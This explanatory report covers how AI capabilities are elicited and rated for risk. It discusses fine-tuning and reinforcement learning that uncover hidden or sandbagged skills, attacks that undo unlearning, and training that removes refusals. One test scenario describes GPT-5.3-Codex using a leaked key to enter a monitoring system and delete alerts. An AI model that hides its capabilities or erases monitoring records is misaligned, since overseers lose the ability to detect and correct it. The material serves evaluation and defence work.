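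Developers have acted before they had proof. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature, while an earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. On a set of hard virology questions, it failed where o3 had failed. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. OpenAI then gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

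Anthropic had made a similar choice for Claude Opus 4. It released the model under ASL-3, its stricter standard of protection against theft and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it said it could not rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic had begun preparing the protections earlier, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

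GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cyber security. This rating means that a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model to pass all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds" on three benchmarks, which is necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating. But it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's hardest test, so Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the rating "a conservative deployment posture".

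Some commentators outside OpenAI have endorsed its precautionary approach. NTI's *Risky Business* presents the ChatGPT agent decision as good practice for other developers. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi states the rule as "If you don’t know that it isn’t High, then it is High." For biology, OpenAI argues that it would be unacceptable to wait and see whether an attack happens before choosing safeguards.

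But these decisions all followed tests. OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.2-Codex as "High" in cyber security because the model fell short of the threshold for consistency. If weak elicitation had kept GPT-5.3-Codex below the same threshold, the precaution would not have started. Anthropic also had to rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed protections stricter than ASL-3, because a precaution at one level depends on a test that excludes the level above.

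"We cannot rule it out" is also hard to apply literally as a rule. No test can establish an upper bound on a model's capability, so a developer would have to apply the strictest safeguards to every model. In practice, the developer has to decide how much evidence of weakness is enough, and that evidence comes from elicitation. For cyber security, OpenAI has partly dropped the requirement. According to TechInformed, it plans and tests as if each new model could reach "High". For release decisions, precaution usually shortens E, because suspicion takes less time to establish than proof, but it seldom reduces E to zero.

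### What precaution costs legitimate users

Precaution is a hard choice because it also burdens legitimate users. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent risky requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page acknowledges that the monitors may also flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security, though OpenAI expects this to affect a very small share of traffic. Users could regain full access by proving their identity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a post on Vaughan's personal blog (2026), mentions dozens of complaints about false alarms on the product's public forum. The complaints establish that the problem was real, but not how common it was.

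Even a good monitor will mostly flag legitimate requests if attacks are rare. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its monitor catches 90 of those but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 1,090 requests a day, of which about 1,000 would be legitimate.

Narrow precautions are less of a burden. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 filters at long, connected sequences of help with weapons, not at single facts that anyone can look up. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for what those filters block. Anthropic reported moderately higher computing costs and occasional false alarms.

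Security work is different because defenders do many of the same things as attackers, such as scanning networks, looking for flaws and writing code to check whether a flaw is real. OpenAI says that security professionals may be affected while it adjusts its monitors. Precaution can therefore lengthen R for the people who most need the model's help with repairs. OpenAI has tried to offset this with a "trusted access" programme for verified users, and by offering its security agent free to selected open-source projects. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more broadly that restricting AI systems hinders beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, and recommends that society also prepare to withstand the harms.

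These drawbacks last until the uncertainty is resolved. Anthropic said it would keep testing Claude Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model was below the threshold. Quick elicitation is therefore useful even after a developer has taken precautions, because convincing evidence that a model lacks the capability can free legitimate users from an unnecessary restriction. The testing also has to be thorough, because a hurried test that fails to find the capability is poor grounds for lifting a safeguard.

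### What outside defenders still need to know

Precaution also does little for people outside the developer. A hospital or a software maintainer can't decide what to repair just from knowing that a model is rated "High". The uncertainty behind the rating can also get lost. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity", although the company's documents said only that OpenAI couldn't rule this out.

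The details of a test are much more useful. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to avoid setting off a network's defences. It set off too many alerts, but then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. Once OpenAI closed the gap, the model no longer succeeded. People who run real networks can learn from this to keep keys out of logs and protect alert records. They can also see that the alarms still worked against this model without such a gap.

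Early access to the model can provide the same kind of knowledge. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cyber skills, and gave some major companies early access. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that these companies warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Officials who had been reluctant to regulate AI then signalled an interest in acting. A precautionary rating could have kept Mythos away from attackers for a while, but the companies would not have learned from it that their own systems were at risk.

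A developer's precautions also cover only its own models. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that adversaries, above all states, can match the best models within months, and that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. OpenAI expects strong cyber capabilities to spread rapidly. It says its first safeguards are mainly meant to limit access, and that supporting defenders will be centrally important in the medium term. Once attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards, a hospital has to rely on the repairs it has already made, and it can only have repaired weaknesses that someone had found.

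## How fine-tuning uncovers a capability the model already has

The time that testers and attackers need depends partly on whether the model already has the dangerous skill. A little further training may be enough to bring out an existing skill, while teaching a new one takes more data, more computing and usually more expertise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that this matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent capability, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and easier to predict.

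### Uncovering and teaching

Fine-tuning can make a model more reliable at what it can already do (uncovering) or give it a skill it lacked (teaching), and the two can look the same in test scores. Imagine two models that both score 25% on four-option chemistry questions, the score expected from guessing. One knows the chemistry but has a habit of answering badly, and the other never learned any. After enough training, both might score 70%, but the second model would have had to learn much more from that training.

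One clue is the number of examples. Ten solved problems can't contain much chemistry, so a model that leaps from 25% to 70% after ten of them must have known most of it beforehand. Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits of surprise at the correct answer. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

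EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

The total, called the excess description length, estimates how much useful information the model learned from the data. Suppose a model starts out guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and training lowers the loss to 0.1 bits. If the loss drops that far after two examples, the total is about 1.8 bits. If it falls evenly over a thousand examples, the total is about 450 bits, even though the final loss is the same in both cases.

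*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Uncovering a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits training to a small number of the model's weights, which have little room for new knowledge. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

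Improvement in a subject the training didn't cover is another clue that the model already had the capability. If a model trained only on biology questions also gets better at law, it can't have learned the law from the biology. But the training may have taught it a general method that works in both fields, so this clue can mislead. A third check is to let the original model try each problem many times before any training. If it sometimes succeeds, it already had at least part of the skill.

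The boundary between uncovering a capability and teaching a new one is gradual. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the code numbers of medical terms. The model initially learned faster when it already weakly associated a term with its code, at 21.1% per pass through the data against 9.7% for the other terms. Its gains on these half-known terms ended by the tenth pass, but it kept learning unfamiliar ones until the twentieth.

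### Supervised fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

To measure a capability with supervised fine-tuning, testers first set aside some problems and record the model's score on them. They then collect worked solutions to other problems. At each point in a solution, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The testers then test the model again on the problems they set aside. If they repeat the process with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 solutions, they can plot the score against the number of solutions. A score that jumps early and then levels off suggests that training uncovered a capability the model already had, while a long, steady rise suggests that training taught the model a new one.

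To find out whether they have missed something, the testers need a model whose hidden skill they know in advance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

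On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on some MMLU subjects also unlocked others, and training on code unlocked mathematics and vice versa, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but stayed below its own hidden level, however many it saw. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that a low score after such training is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same problem arises whenever a model is more capable than the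 people who write its demonstrations.

### Undoing an attempt to erase knowledge

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge by "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning actually removes the knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to make 65 versions with less knowledge of hazardous biology. They then attacked each version in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six tampering with the model's weights or internal signals.

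The original model answered 70% of the hazardous-biology questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. Prompts alone raised scores to 39% at most. Tampering raised them to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples added more than 25 points for six of the methods.

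Fine-tuning seems much more likely to have uncovered existing knowledge than to have taught it again. The training texts were biology papers, but so few of them could hardly have replaced a field's worth of lost knowledge, and the recovered scores stopped at about the original level. The exception was a method called TAR, where only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the score by more than ten points. But TAR had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently, which makes its resistance less impressive. These results come from one small model and a multiple-choice test, so they don't show that unlearning would fail equally fast elsewhere, or that the recovered knowledge would be useful in a laboratory.

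Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what clever prompting might achieve. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from AISI, which most of the team couldn't see, on 60 of them. Testers who don't have time to search for every jailbreak can therefore learn a good deal from a short training run.

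### Is training necessary?

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which changes the signals inside a model as it runs but not its weights. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the earlier study found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills but steering failed to, and recommended fine-tuning.

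The 2026 paper disputes the verdict on steering. Its steering method matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models and recovered hidden coding skill in three models that specialise in code. This method takes little more computation than running the model, so it could save testers time. However, the success on code is narrower, and the demonstration relies on locks that researchers built. Another follow-up, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), still uses supervised fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as a strong baseline and calls it the most widely adopted approach.

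### Why reinforcement learning needs occasional success

Reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can recognise a correct result. In one common form, each round of training works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. With one success in 16, the average is 0.0625, so the success gets +0.9375 and each failure gets −0.0625.
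4. The software adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.
5. The adjusted model starts the next round.

If all 16 attempts fail, the average is zero, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the chance that a group of k attempts contains at least one success:

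| Success chance per attempt (p) | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Chance of a success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 2.5% |

Long tasks easily end up in the bottom rows. *E3-TIR* (2026) gives the example of a task with ten steps and a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

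The problem is common in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and the model solved fewer than half of the problems even once. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the task was far too hard for the model and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

A run like that can easily mislead a tester, because a model can fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a problem that a model solves 5% of the time. The model will fail all of its first eight attempts about two times in three, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

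Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a run needs. They trained small models from scratch on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but switching to another tool is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key.

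The expected number of groups containing a successful switch predicted whether a run would learn the switch. A run with about 35 expected groups had a 50% chance of learning it. The chance was about 10% with 10 expected groups and about 90% with 80. When the researchers gave the runs at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 succeeded. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and these tiny models, so testers can't apply it to a frontier model. But the experiment shows that a skill can seem absent only because the model had too little training.

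Testers can also raise p before they start reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that its success depended heavily on the quality of the locked model's visible answers. Training the model on mediocre demonstrations first often led to high scores in fewer steps. Qu and colleagues instead showed the model the opening of a human solution and let it finish the problem. The model could then apply what it learned to problems without the hint, and it solved 10% more of a set of hard problems.

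### A borderline case

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model seemed able to solve only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model's single most likely answer to each problem was wrong, but it solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. By this test, the training had only made the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

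In another model, much of the early gain came from better formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. When Du and colleagues trained the model for 2,000 more steps, correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%, which they regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning. The same training method therefore seems to have mainly uncovered existing skill at first and then added some new skill.

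The effect of making a rare answer common can be large enough to look like a new skill. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* gives a formula for training that penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour. If answer a earns reward R_a and answer b earns R_b, the training changes their relative odds to

new odds of a against b = old odds × exp((R_a − R_b) / β)

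where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the correct answer starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 against a wrong one, and earns one more point of reward. With β = 0.2, the model gives the correct answer about 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about 69% of the time. A small change in the training settings can thus make a skill seem to appear suddenly, although the model could always produce the answer.

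Researchers disagree about how far this explains reinforcement learning in general. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) claims that every line of reasoning in the trained models studied was already present in the original models. Training raised the average score but reduced the number of problems that a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

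*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a counter-example. On one family of programming puzzles, the original model solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle, and after reinforcement learning in stages it solved the whole family. If the original model's chance of success had been 1% per attempt, it would almost certainly have solved some of the 100 test puzzles. But a chance of one in 100,000 would fit the result, so it doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill entirely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved.

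When estimating how long an attacker would need, it is more useful to know how often the model showed the skill before fine-tuning. An attacker can find a skill that appears in 1% of attempts by trying a few hundred times, but may be unable to reach one that appears once in 100,000 attempts without well-planned training.

### What sets the calendar time

Each round of reinforcement learning starts from the weights the previous round produced, so in the basic method the rounds have to run one after another. If a run needs 200 rounds and each attempt lasts 30 minutes, the attempts alone take 100 hours, or about four days. With 8-hour attempts, they take 1,600 hours, or about 67 days.

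Parallel computing allows more attempts in each round, which helps when success is rare, but the rounds must still run one after another. Suppose each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.0001 and the model makes a group of 16 attempts at each problem. Over 200 rounds, a run with 10 problems per round would produce only about three groups containing a success, on average, while a run with 1,000 problems per round would produce about 320. If an attempt takes 8 hours, both runs take about 67 days.

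Each round also has to wait for its slowest attempt. *Heddle* (2026) measured a training run in which the longest attempt took over four times as long as the median. At that ratio, if the median attempt took 30 minutes, 200 rounds would take more than 400 hours instead of 100. Extra machines don't solve this, because a model writes its tokens in order. *DORA* (2026) states that the delay from very long answers "cannot be flattened by adding compute". Testers could cut off slow attempts, but those may be the ones that would have succeeded, and *DORA* describes them as indispensable for learning.

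A better option is to let training continue while slow attempts finish. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) did this while training a model to do machine-learning engineering, and cut the average round from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes. At that rate, 200 rounds would take about 7 days instead of 13. However, some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. *Seer* (2025) notes that many practitioners still prefer to wait for slow attempts because training is more stable.

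Splitting training into separate short runs makes it less likely to succeed. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided one training budget among eight fresh starts, at least one run learned the switch in only 3 of 10 experiments, compared with 9 of 10 when they used the whole budget on one continuous run. Separate runs are still useful for comparing methods.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids most of this delay because the model doesn't have to attempt the task during training. The slow part is getting good demonstrations. These may already exist for a multiple-choice test, but an expert may need days to write one for a long cyber operation.

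### Do artificially hidden skills resemble natural ones?

Researchers hide skills on purpose because they know of few natural cases, so it is hard to judge how typical their results are. Greenblatt and colleagues name three possible differences between password-locked skills and naturally hidden ones. A password lock may rest on a simple internal rule, while a natural skill may depend on context in more complicated ways. The locked model had also practised the task to a high standard, which may make the skill easier to uncover than a natural one. Its weak answers occasionally succeeded, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward.

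They tested part of this worry by training very small models with the lock in place from the beginning, instead of adding it afterwards. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number was still small. The experiment used a toy task of chaining simple functions, so it only partly answers the worry.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on a single problem could significantly improve a model's mathematics. One problem adds almost no knowledge, so this supports the idea that ordinary models contain skill that a little training can bring out, even when nobody has hidden it. But these models could already do some mathematics, and the researchers knew which skill to look for. A skill could be much harder to find if the model had never shown it and testers had neither good demonstrations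 nor a reliable way to score answers. It would be harder still to find if the model actively resisted the training.

Locked models are still a good way to check the testers. A developer can lock a known skill behind a password in a copy of its own model, then ask the testing team to recover the skill without the password. If the team can't, its failure to find a dangerous skill in the real model is weak evidence that the skill isn't there.

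## How much more can be got from a model that is already well trained

Fine-tuning can recover a skill that researchers have hidden in a model, but developers rarely hide skills in the models they sell. They spend months on post-training to make those models as useful as possible. People guarding against misuse need to know how much more capable outsiders could make these models after release, and what that would cost.

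### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C scores 40%, and a new way of prompting lifts it to 50%. If a model without the new prompting would have needed C′ to reach 50%, then

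compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues describe a case involving mathematical word problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy of the model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. Together they beat a version with 175 billion weights that wrote only one solution to each problem. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version took 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the judge took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then took 200 times as much compute to produce.

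Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
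| Teaching the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained judge | Over 26 on word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they point out that inventors of a method tend to choose tests on which it does well. A huge gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. Their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for one pair of methods on a mathematics benchmark, and they consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

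The gains also don't simply multiply. Two methods that each give a gain of 10 would give 100 together if they were independent, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower. An outsider also can't get the same gain again from a method the developer has already applied. Standard tools and prompting methods have since become ubiquitous, as Goemans and colleagues note, so the table mostly shows how much post-training and good scaffolds added when they were new.

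### METR's test of GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much more capability could be gained from a model after its developer had post-trained it. On 195 tasks in programming, system administration, web research, estimation and similar work, GPT-4 with only pre-training succeeded 5% of the time in a simple scaffold. The version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30% of the tasks in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%.

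OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the two errors were independent, the true gain from METR's work could have been anything from zero to about 16 points, or more than half of OpenAI's gain.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to greatly improve a model that has already been competently trained to act as an agent. The study may have overstated the gains, because METR chose tasks of about the right difficulty for these agents and spent only a day or two on getting the raw model to perform. It may also have understated them, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered only supervised training. OpenAI had also probably paid more attention to ordinary tasks than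 to dangerous ones, so easy improvements may have remained on the dangerous tasks.

The token budget now looks like the study's most dated feature. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task and found that GPT-4's performance had levelled off by then. A larger budget would therefore have improved its results little, but later models have behaved differently.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

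OpenAI ran a more aggressive test before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train a gpt-oss model much further but couldn't build one from scratch. The team simulated the attacker by training a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

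They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its ability on general science questions. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser on specialist question sets and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cyber security, they trained it with a command line and a browser on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The team compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, with browsing. The fine-tuned model still couldn't match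 human experts at debugging protocols.

Most of this improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the rise there is little evidence that the model learned any biology. A tester with a helpful-only model and a good browsing tool would have seen much of the gain without the specialised training. The team also tried using more computing on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer, but the scores didn't change.

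In cyber security, the training made little difference. The score on professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model tested, including o3, failed completely without hints. Anti-refusal training and browsing, which had helped in biology, did little here because the original model had never refused these exercises and browsing produced helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or dropping a promising approach too soon, which OpenAI had already worked hard to reduce in its ordinary post-training.

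The team also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts, which brought no improvement, and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, which brought only a little. They estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional exercises through repetition, but would need 367 attempts per exercise. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

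Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached gpt-oss's full capability. Their training sets were small and contained no real zero-day flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had improved results by having a model delegate work to copies of itself. They did no further pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, though halving the biology data seemed to have weakened gpt-oss only slightly. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those models could do.

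OpenAI's study covers one model and one team, and OpenAI was judging its own release. Within these limits, it is the best public evidence that a well-equipped outsider would have gained little cyber security capability by training the model further. A real attacker with the same budget would probably have had worse training methods than OpenAI, but might have had better data or a better scaffold.

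### Frontier cyber capability since gpt-oss

Cyber capability has risen quickly since then, mostly because developers have built better models. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later AISI test, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per test, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the result on the second network.

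More recently, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber capability has also grown faster than AISI projected. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the revised trend.

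None of this contradicts the gpt-oss study, which tested what an attacker could add to one model. But the study's reassurance depended on the state of the frontier in August 2025, when no model OpenAI had tested came near "High" in cyber security. An attacker today wouldn't choose gpt-oss as a starting point, because open-weight models have improved along with closed ones, which they trail by 4 to 7 months by AISI's estimate.

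### What more computing buys

Letting a model work for longer is the simplest improvement an outsider can make. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised token budgets well beyond the usual ones. Their scaffold summarised earlier work whenever the model's memory filled up, and let the model submit an answer many times. The table gives the average gain for six models. The last column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, because some budgets grew much more than others.

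| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
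| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |

TerminalBench showed almost no gain, but its token budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. All ten models that AISI had tested on capture-the-flag exercises with up to 50 million tokens were also still improving at the limit, as were three of the five it had tested on The Last Ones with up to 100 million.

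The mathematics figure is uncertain, since it comes from 12 problems and its margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right. This scoring suits hacking better than medical questions, where someone has to pick one answer and trust it. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't.

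Large token budgets have become more useful with newer models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, dates the change to November 2025. Earlier models tended to lose track of long tasks and mostly wasted extra tokens, but newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million, or 5 to 6 points per doubling. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

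According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a human expert one minute, millions on one-hour tasks, and billions on one-week tasks. A test capped at 100 million tokens would therefore miss the week-long tasks, even if the model could do them. At AISI's average price, a billion tokens would cost at least $200, which is more than most testers spend on an attempt but very little for a criminal group.

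Extra computing can help attackers more than defenders on some tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but didn't meaningfully improve results on a defensive benchmark called BOTS. Two benchmarks aren't enough to show that attackers benefit more overall, particularly since defenders also hunt for flaws. In AI research, *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's results improved as it used more tokens.

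More tokens can't fully replace a better model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of models on graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with about 111,000 for the others. The ratio here is 14, though the paper gives the general rate as roughly 25 times as many tokens. In each period examined, extra tokens brought diminishing gains and eventually none, although newer models could usually use more tokens before the gains stopped.

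### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Memory can matter even more than computing power. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The higher score cost about $19,000 to obtain, and the lower one about $26,000.

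The difference came from the harness, the test's scaffold. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the history when it grew too long. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, but this hardly matters, because at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with reasoning turned off.

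OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July. The harness it examined deleted the oldest moves once the history became long and discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

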